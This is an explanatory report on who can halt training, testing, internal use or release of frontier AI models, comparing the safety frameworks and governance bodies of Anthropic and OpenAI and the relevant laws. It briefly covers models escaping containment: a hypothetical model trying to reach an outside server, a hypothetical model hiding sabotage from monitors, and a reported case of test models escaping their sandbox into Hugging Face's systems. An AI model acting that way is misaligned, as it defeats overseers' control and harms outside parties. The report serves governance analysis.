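# Who holds the authority to act when an AI lab's safety alarm fires

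## What is a safety alarm, and what is authority to act on it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models can write software, help with laboratory work and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a model may also evade its developer's controls. The companies therefore test and monitor their models and publish policies on what they will do if something looks wrong.

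A safety alarm is any sign that a model may be dangerous or outside its permitted limits. After an alarm, someone has to decide whether work continues. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision, rather than to advise on it or be told about it. Stop authority is the decision right to halt a model's training, testing, internal use or release.

### Four kinds of alarm

Company policies give the most space to test results near a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. Suppose a lab sets its threshold at giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. It asks two groups of students to plan a harmless task of similar difficulty, one group with the model and one without. The lab decided beforehand that a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups would count as crossing the threshold, and the measured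 gap is 24. Then a tester notices that the model refused about a tenth of the students' questions, so the true gap may be larger.

Such a result is not a clear yes or no. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A company can handle this uncertainty with a "cannot rule out" standard, under which it treats a threshold as crossed when tests fail to show that the model is still below it. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested setting a lower "buffer" threshold that triggers action before the model reaches the level that matters.

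A monitor's alert comes faster and is harder to interpret. For example, at 3:10 on a Sunday morning, software monitoring a training run flags a log entry showing that the model has tried forty times to reach an outside server while practising programming tasks in a sealed environment. The model may be trying to get out, or a badly configured tool may be checking for updates whenever it starts. One engineer is on call, and the run is using thousands of chips.

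Employees' concerns often don't rest on a test score. For example, an engineer preparing a launch might realise that the safety team tested a three-week-old version of the model, and that the version going to customers has had more training since. No test has found anything dangerous, but the results are for a different version. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, let staff report this sort of concern anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, if they suspected a breach of it.

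Some alarms come from people with no access to the company. For example, a university researcher might find that a released model gives instructions it should refuse when the request is formatted as a table, and the only address on the company's website might belong to customer support. In 2023, the UK government listed clear, user-friendly channels for such reports among its good practices. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, added a channel outside the companies by letting members of the public report a "critical safety incident", defined as any of a short list of grave events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies.

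Concerns and outside reports should count as alarms, just as test scores do, because tests can miss risks. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk, and proposed that developers also consider "concerning and unexpected observations" from less structured exploration.

### What there is to stop

A halt can apply to four activities. Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting billions of numerical parameters (the weights) on large clusters of chips over weeks or months. Testing means running the model to find out what it can do. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, for instance to write code, before releasing it or without releasing it at all. Release makes the model available to customers or the public.

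Holding back a release doesn't stop the other three. The UK government pointed out that merely developing a high-risk system can do harm if the system leaks, is stolen, or causes damage during internal deployment. Testing has its own hazards because a thorough test removes protections, so the model being tested may be less restrained than the one customers eventually get. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests on versions of a model without the safety training that could hide an ability, and for testers to allow for the extra tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker would have.

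Company policies cover these activities unevenly. METR compared twelve policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean firm Naver set conditions only for deployment, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic only for development, and the Canadian developer Cohere for neither. None of the nine elements METR compared concerned calling off a test.

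Where one company's framework covers both release and development, different findings can trigger different stops. Under G42's framework, inadequate safeguards against misuse restrict a model's deployment, while inadequate security against theft pauses further development of its capabilities. Under Meta's, a "high" risk meant the company would not release the model, and a "critical" risk that it could not mitigate meant it would stop development.

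A manager who can postpone a launch may have no say over a training run in another department, or over the company's engineers who already use the model every day. The word "deployment" can obscure this limit. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and mentions extensive internal use separately. Authority over "deployment" in that sense does not cover the company's own use of the model.

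### Advising, deciding, vetoing, overseeing, being informed

Several people usually have a role in what follows an alarm. Asking what happens when they disagree shows how their roles differ.

After the borderline biology test, the head of the evaluation team might write that the launch should wait. If this is advice, the chief executive can launch anyway. OpenAI's framework worked this way in the version that METR quotes. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviewed the safeguards and made recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, made the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

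A veto would let the head of evaluation prevent a launch but not order one. Vetoes often come from rules that require joint approval. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed "the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve temporary safeguards when the required ones were not ready. If this means both must approve, either could block the use of temporary safeguards by withholding consent.

Oversight tends to act on the decision-maker more than on the decision. A board committee may be able to request records, question the chief executive and eventually replace the executive, but still have no power to delay a launch set for the next morning. Some overseers can also reverse a decision, which means they hold a decision right as well. Whether an overseer has that right depends on the exact wording of the rule.

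A right to be informed gives its holder the least power to act. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The office learns of the danger from these summaries, but they give it no power to halt anything.

### One warning, from detection to report

The Sunday alert shows how a warning travels. Detection came first, and it depended on choices made months earlier about what to monitor and which logs to keep. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act, states that information leading up to a serious incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company becomes aware of the incident.

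The next step is triage, in which the engineer on call judges whether the alert is real and how bad it could be. This judgment matters more than the engineer's rank suggests, because a warning filed as a configuration error goes no further. What happens to the run in the meantime depends on the rule. Meta's framework called for a pause in development while the company investigated a model that appeared to make a catastrophic attack scenario possible. When early tests could not rule out a hazardous ability, G42's answer was deeper testing. A default to stop is a rule that work halts unless someone shows in time that the warning is false, so the engineer's uncertainty is enough to halt the run. Without that rule, the run can continue while the engineer is still uncertain.

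At twenty to four the engineer still cannot explain the connections and phones the head of training, who wakes the safety lead. This is escalation, which means passing a warning up to people with more authority, under set rules or by judgement. The warning can lose detail on the way. For example, "Forty attempts to reach an unknown server, cause unclear" may reach the top as "possible network fault in the run".

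At five o'clock the head of training decides to pause the run. Action is a separate stage, because somebody with the right access has to stop the jobs, cut the network connection and save the model's state for study. The order has little effect if the only person who can carry it out is on a flight. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to preparing and rehearsing procedures for pausing training and for other emergencies.

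The last stage is reporting the alarm to colleagues, the board and sometimes a government. Most alarms will never meet a legal definition of an incident. For those that do, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so they may never start if the warning is dropped at triage.

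### Where the written rules come from

Most written rules on these matters are in frontier safety frameworks, in which companies publish how they test for severe risks and how they will respond. The idea dates from 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up. METR favoured wide adoption but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's capabilities exceeded its safety procedures.

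OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The text let each company choose who would have the power to stop development or deployment. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published policies, by METR's count.

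Legislators then made the practice a legal duty. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but following the Code remains optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

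These laws mostly require companies to have a framework and disclose it. SB 53 requires "internal governance practices" but doesn't specify an office that must be able to stop a model, and companies that sign the EU Code have to describe how they allocate responsibility for risk. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

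The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Any statement about who may stop a model at a given company therefore applies to one version of that company's policy.

### Authority on paper and in use

A rule that names the decision-maker may still leave open who decides in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks the project that is best for the superior. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e*. When only the subordinate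 succeeds, the superior does best to accept the subordinate's recommendation, provided their interests are not too far apart, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

As an invented example, if a chief executive masters the evidence in one case out of five, and the staff who prepare the recommendation do so in nine out of ten, the staff in effect decide 72% of cases, although only the chief executive can sign. In the model, overload and urgency both shift control to subordinates, because a superior with too many decisions or too little time learns less about each. Both are likely in the week before a launch. Control passes to whoever briefs the chief executive, which may be the safety team but may also be the team that built the AI model and wants it released.

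In the remaining 8% of cases, neither side has learned anything. Aghion and Tirole assume that no project then goes ahead, because an uninformed superior would not start one. But a training run is already under way when the alarm sounds. If nobody works out what the warning means, the run continues unless the company's default is to stop or someone with access to the machines halts it anyway.

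## Who decides at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about a dangerous model. This rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as the current version on 2 December. In one kind of case, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the decision.

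Most of these decision rights concern the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through misalignment or automated research. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

### What each office may do

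| Office | Approves, and can block by refusing | Can initiate | Hears about or advises on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, with the chief executive; relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model | Changes to the policy, with the chief executive | Staff reports of breaches |
| Chief executive | Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them, with the officer | Changes to the policy, with the officer | Feedback on draft reports |
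| Board | Changes to the policy; Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | | Other Risk Reports, after approval; choice of outside reviewers |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; choice of outside reviewers | An outside review | Other Risk Reports, after approval; changes to the policy |

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The officer's power to approve individual decisions matters because Anthropic can release a new model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't say how that analysis is approved. For a riskier internal model, the company has 30 days to publish after recognising the risk, and the model may already be in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published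 in August, describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy doesn't say who can fail a model at that review.

The chief executive and the officer jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company does next, with no tie-break if they disagree. The natural reading is that either can block a Risk Report by refusing to approve it. The officer's position is probably weaker, since the policy has no rule on who appoints or may dismiss the officer.

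The board has more power over the rules than over particular models. It approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees cannot veto a change, even one that removes their own powers. They influence the board by choosing some of its members. The trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them.

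### From a required halt to a permitted one

Anthropic's policy used to link an alarm more closely to a halt. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place, as it did in 2025 with the protections it calls ASL-3, or hold the model back. From October 2024, the company also had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below a threshold.

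Someone still had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

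Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old system. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that can automate AI research, for instance, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its own chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plans for itself are narrower: ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attacks on its own safeguards.

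Two commitments to delay survive, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

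Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so the first commitment may rarely apply.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Under the current text, the company "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, even where no commitment requires one. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it doesn't change who can order a pause or require anyone to do so.

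### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer stops to add protections while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. It also concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

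Critics respond that a safety promise means little if it no longer applies when competitors are careless. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the organisers cited the dropped pause commitment. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Some of them argue that it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

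One weakness of the collective-action argument is that every developer in a close race can cite the others as a reason to continue. If they all do, nobody stops, however high the total risk. Anthropic also gave up the commitment in advance, acknowledging in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's conduct since then suggests that it can tolerate at least a short delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had pushed back the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company might extend it in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares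 rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the financial cost, and six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended halt that version 2.2 could have required. But Anthropic chose to slow down without waiting for its competitors.

### When two signatures are not enough

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. As an invented example, suppose competitors' models create a 3% chance of some catastrophe this year, and Anthropic's new model would create the same chance if it were the only model in the world. Releasing it might raise the total only to 3.2%, because most people who would misuse it can already use a competitor's. The model's absolute risk is 3%, and its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

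A company that considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, can justify almost anything in a dangerous enough market. Anthropic's policy therefore requires Risk Reports to acknowledge high absolute risk even when marginal risk is low. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

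Suppose Anthropic is already using a new model for autonomous research when its experts draft a Risk Report on the situation as of 10 January. They find that the model might be able to hide sabotage from the company's monitors, and that the risk from such models across the industry is high. Colleagues review the draft, and one objects that the monitors miss a fifth of the model's sessions. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the objection attached.

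Under the policy, the two executives could stop using the model without anyone else's approval. They could also decide that the benefits justify the risk whatever competitors do. They would then approve the report and promptly send it to the board and the Trust, with their decision and the internal feedback. Or they could reason that stopping would hardly reduce the total danger, because two competitors will have similar models with weaker protections by April. If that argument plays a major role in their decision, they cannot proceed without the board and the Trust.

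The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the board and the Trust receive the report on 3 February, any outside reviewer gets it within a week and has 30 days to comment, so the comments could arrive as late as 12 March. But a Risk Report must describe the situation as it stood no more than 30 days before publication, so Anthropic has to publish by 9 February. The board and the Trust may therefore have to decide a month before they see the outside review. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews first, and may later require it.

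The board approves the report on 7 February, and the Trust signs last. If the trustees refuse, the executives have no approved report to rely on. But the model has been in use since before 10 January. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to suspend it while the Trust deliberates, or specify what happens to it if the Trust refuses.

The rule also depends on someone recognising that marginal risk played a major role. The executives make that judgement first, and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its terms. If the report justifies the risk by the benefits alone and mentions competitors only as background, two signatures are enough.

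### A threshold met in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

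A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, making two years' progress in one. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

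Whoever makes this estimate has considerable control over whether the alarm sounds. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also revised its definition of the threshold in April and July.

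Under version 2.2, meeting a similar threshold, also for "dramatic acceleration", would have obliged Anthropic to put the required safeguards in place or stop. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for the company's own planned measures. An outside review also becomes compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The two commitments to delay apply only if the conditions about competitors hold. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

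Lotz reports that Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it internally in research to make later models more capable. Amodei has proposed a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to Nolan. A wait gives staff time to find a problem, but someone would still have to decide to extend it.

### Could the Trust force a stop?

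The trustees may read a Risk Report and disagree with the two executives' decision to accept a high risk because of the benefits. The approval rule doesn't apply in that case, so the trustees have no approval to withhold.

Since version 3.2 of the policy, introduced in April 2026, the trustees can request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, and they receive regular briefings. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this could give the Trust more real authority, because trustees who understand the evidence depend less on the executives' account of it. But the policy doesn't suspend anything during a review, and the reviewer's conclusions aren't binding. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Under the current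 policy, a finding like that would not oblige the company to stop anything. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trustees had not requested a review of the August report by the time it came out.

The trustees could also apply public pressure. They already contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and an open objection from them would embarrass the company. But outsiders might struggle to judge who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

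The Trust's strongest power is appointing directors, since a board can normally replace a chief executive. Replacing one this way would take time, and the founders might be able to resist it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the share prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to take control only once enough founders have left, and sees it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

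The trustees could therefore block a decision that openly relied on marginal risk, if they held firm and nobody overruled them, but they could not halt a training run as soon as an alarm fires. Only the executives or their staff could order that. Version 3.4 no longer includes the 2025 commitment to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training.

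## Who decides at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model goes ahead. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Altman doesn't need a safety officer's agreement. But a committee of OpenAI's board can halt any release, and Anthropic's policy gives neither its board nor its Trust such a general power.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the internal chain of decisions. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general defines what the committee can do, and a May 2026 compliance document adds a role for the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

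### From test results to a launch

The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including the model's own improvement. OpenAI tracks them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs tight security while OpenAI develops it and may need further safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

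Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the automated tests leave doubt, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones.

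The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designate, who can reject it and who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Appendix B of the framework, which sets out these roles, also lets leadership decide without the group taking part. The group therefore can't "filibuster" a launch by asking for more time.

OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the group that advises it, who serve one-year terms. It appoints the group's chair too, who makes any final decision the group needs. Suppose six of eight members want three more weeks to test whether users can talk a new model into answering dangerous questions about pathogens, but the chair and one colleague think the existing tests are enough. The chair can decide that the group will advise Altman to launch. Altman could also launch against the group's advice if the chair sided with the six.

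The group does make a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to disaster. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, which matters because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. An executive who overrules the group therefore risks having staff find out, which may discourage a reckless launch but doesn't prevent one.

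### The halt at "Critical"

Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI must halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at that level and had not specified any such safeguards or controls. It expected to update the framework before one of its models reached the threshold.

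No office at OpenAI has the specific task of ordering this halt, so the decision falls to leadership. Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework, after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The executives bound by the halt can therefore end it by approving a new standard, unless the board overrules them. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the policy.

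OpenAI has since had to apply the rule. *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity ability. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, says the company had not added a Critical standard to the framework by then. The campaign argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Astra that the framework was supposed to settle in advance.

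In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. In late September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No third version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have been published by early December, so version 2 still governs who decides.

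Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. OpenAI uses its ordinary approval process, in which the chief executive can approve the change alone.

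### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

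Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring put a more direct power in writing. The business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

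In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the committee can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A borderline test result, or a member's doubts about the quality of the tests, could therefore be enough for the committee to act.

The committee is part of the Foundation, not the company. On safety and security issues, its members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

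The memorandum mentions a halt only for releases. For training and internal use, the committee must rely on a different clause, which promises it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The clause refers to practices in "model development and deployment", so it may extend to a training run. The details depend on a board resolution of September 2024 and on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language.

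If the committee can't decide, what happens next could depend on the wording of the contract. An undecided committee delays the launch if the company needs its approval before acting, but if the committee only has the power to intervene, the launch goes ahead until it does.

Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, suggests that releases do wait for the committee. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models," that its questions before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee's authority works in practice, though it comes from the committee's own chair. The public doesn't know why the committee requested the two delays or how long they lasted, and neither request shows what would happen if Altman refused.

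The committee also depends on what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The critics could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier containment failures. A part-time committee can more easily hold back a release, which has a planned date, than stop a training run overnight. For the most urgent alerts, OpenAI pages teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

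Most of the Foundation directors who oversaw the company also sat on its board. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only one who did not. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring.

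Paul Christiano appears to fill the second place. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee, and he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and its model evaluations. His appointment gives the committee no new formal power, but he can interpret test results himself, so he has less need to accept the company's interpretation. That should give the committee more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

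### A second framework and an Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under California's SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code of Practice calls for. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it has direct legal force, because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to comply.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older framework. The newer document contains no rule to halt development at a Critical level, and it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It is broader in other respects. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the older framework's definition of severe harm, and it adds the risks of large-scale manipulation and losing control of a model.

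According to the new framework, OpenAI has out of caution treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI describes this "cannot rule out" standard as past practice and doesn't commit to applying it every time. Whether a threshold has been reached remains a "holistic judgment".

The new framework adds little about who makes that judgment. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but the text doesn't name the person who approves it. The new framework is legally binding, yet it refers readers to Appendix B of the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides.

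OpenAI divides responsibility by territory. OpenAI OpCo LLC, a US company, is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". Systemic risk is the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee oversee important changes to the framework.

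The framework doesn't mention any power for the Irish directors to stop a model. Since directors normally control what their own company sells, they might be able to refuse to offer a model in the EU, but training and internal use in the United States would continue.

| Body | Release | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Recommends |
| Chief executive or designate | Decides | Decides |
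| Safety and Security Committee | Can halt | Approval right of uncertain scope |
| Foundation board | Can reverse a decision | Can reverse a decision |
| OpenAI Ireland's board | Oversees risk for EU purposes | No stated power |

Including the Foundation board in this table involves some interpretation. The Preparedness Framework refers only to "the Board" because OpenAI wrote it before the restructuring created two boards. The Foundation's board is the more likely meaning because the committee now belongs to the Foundation.

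### Who prepares the evidence?

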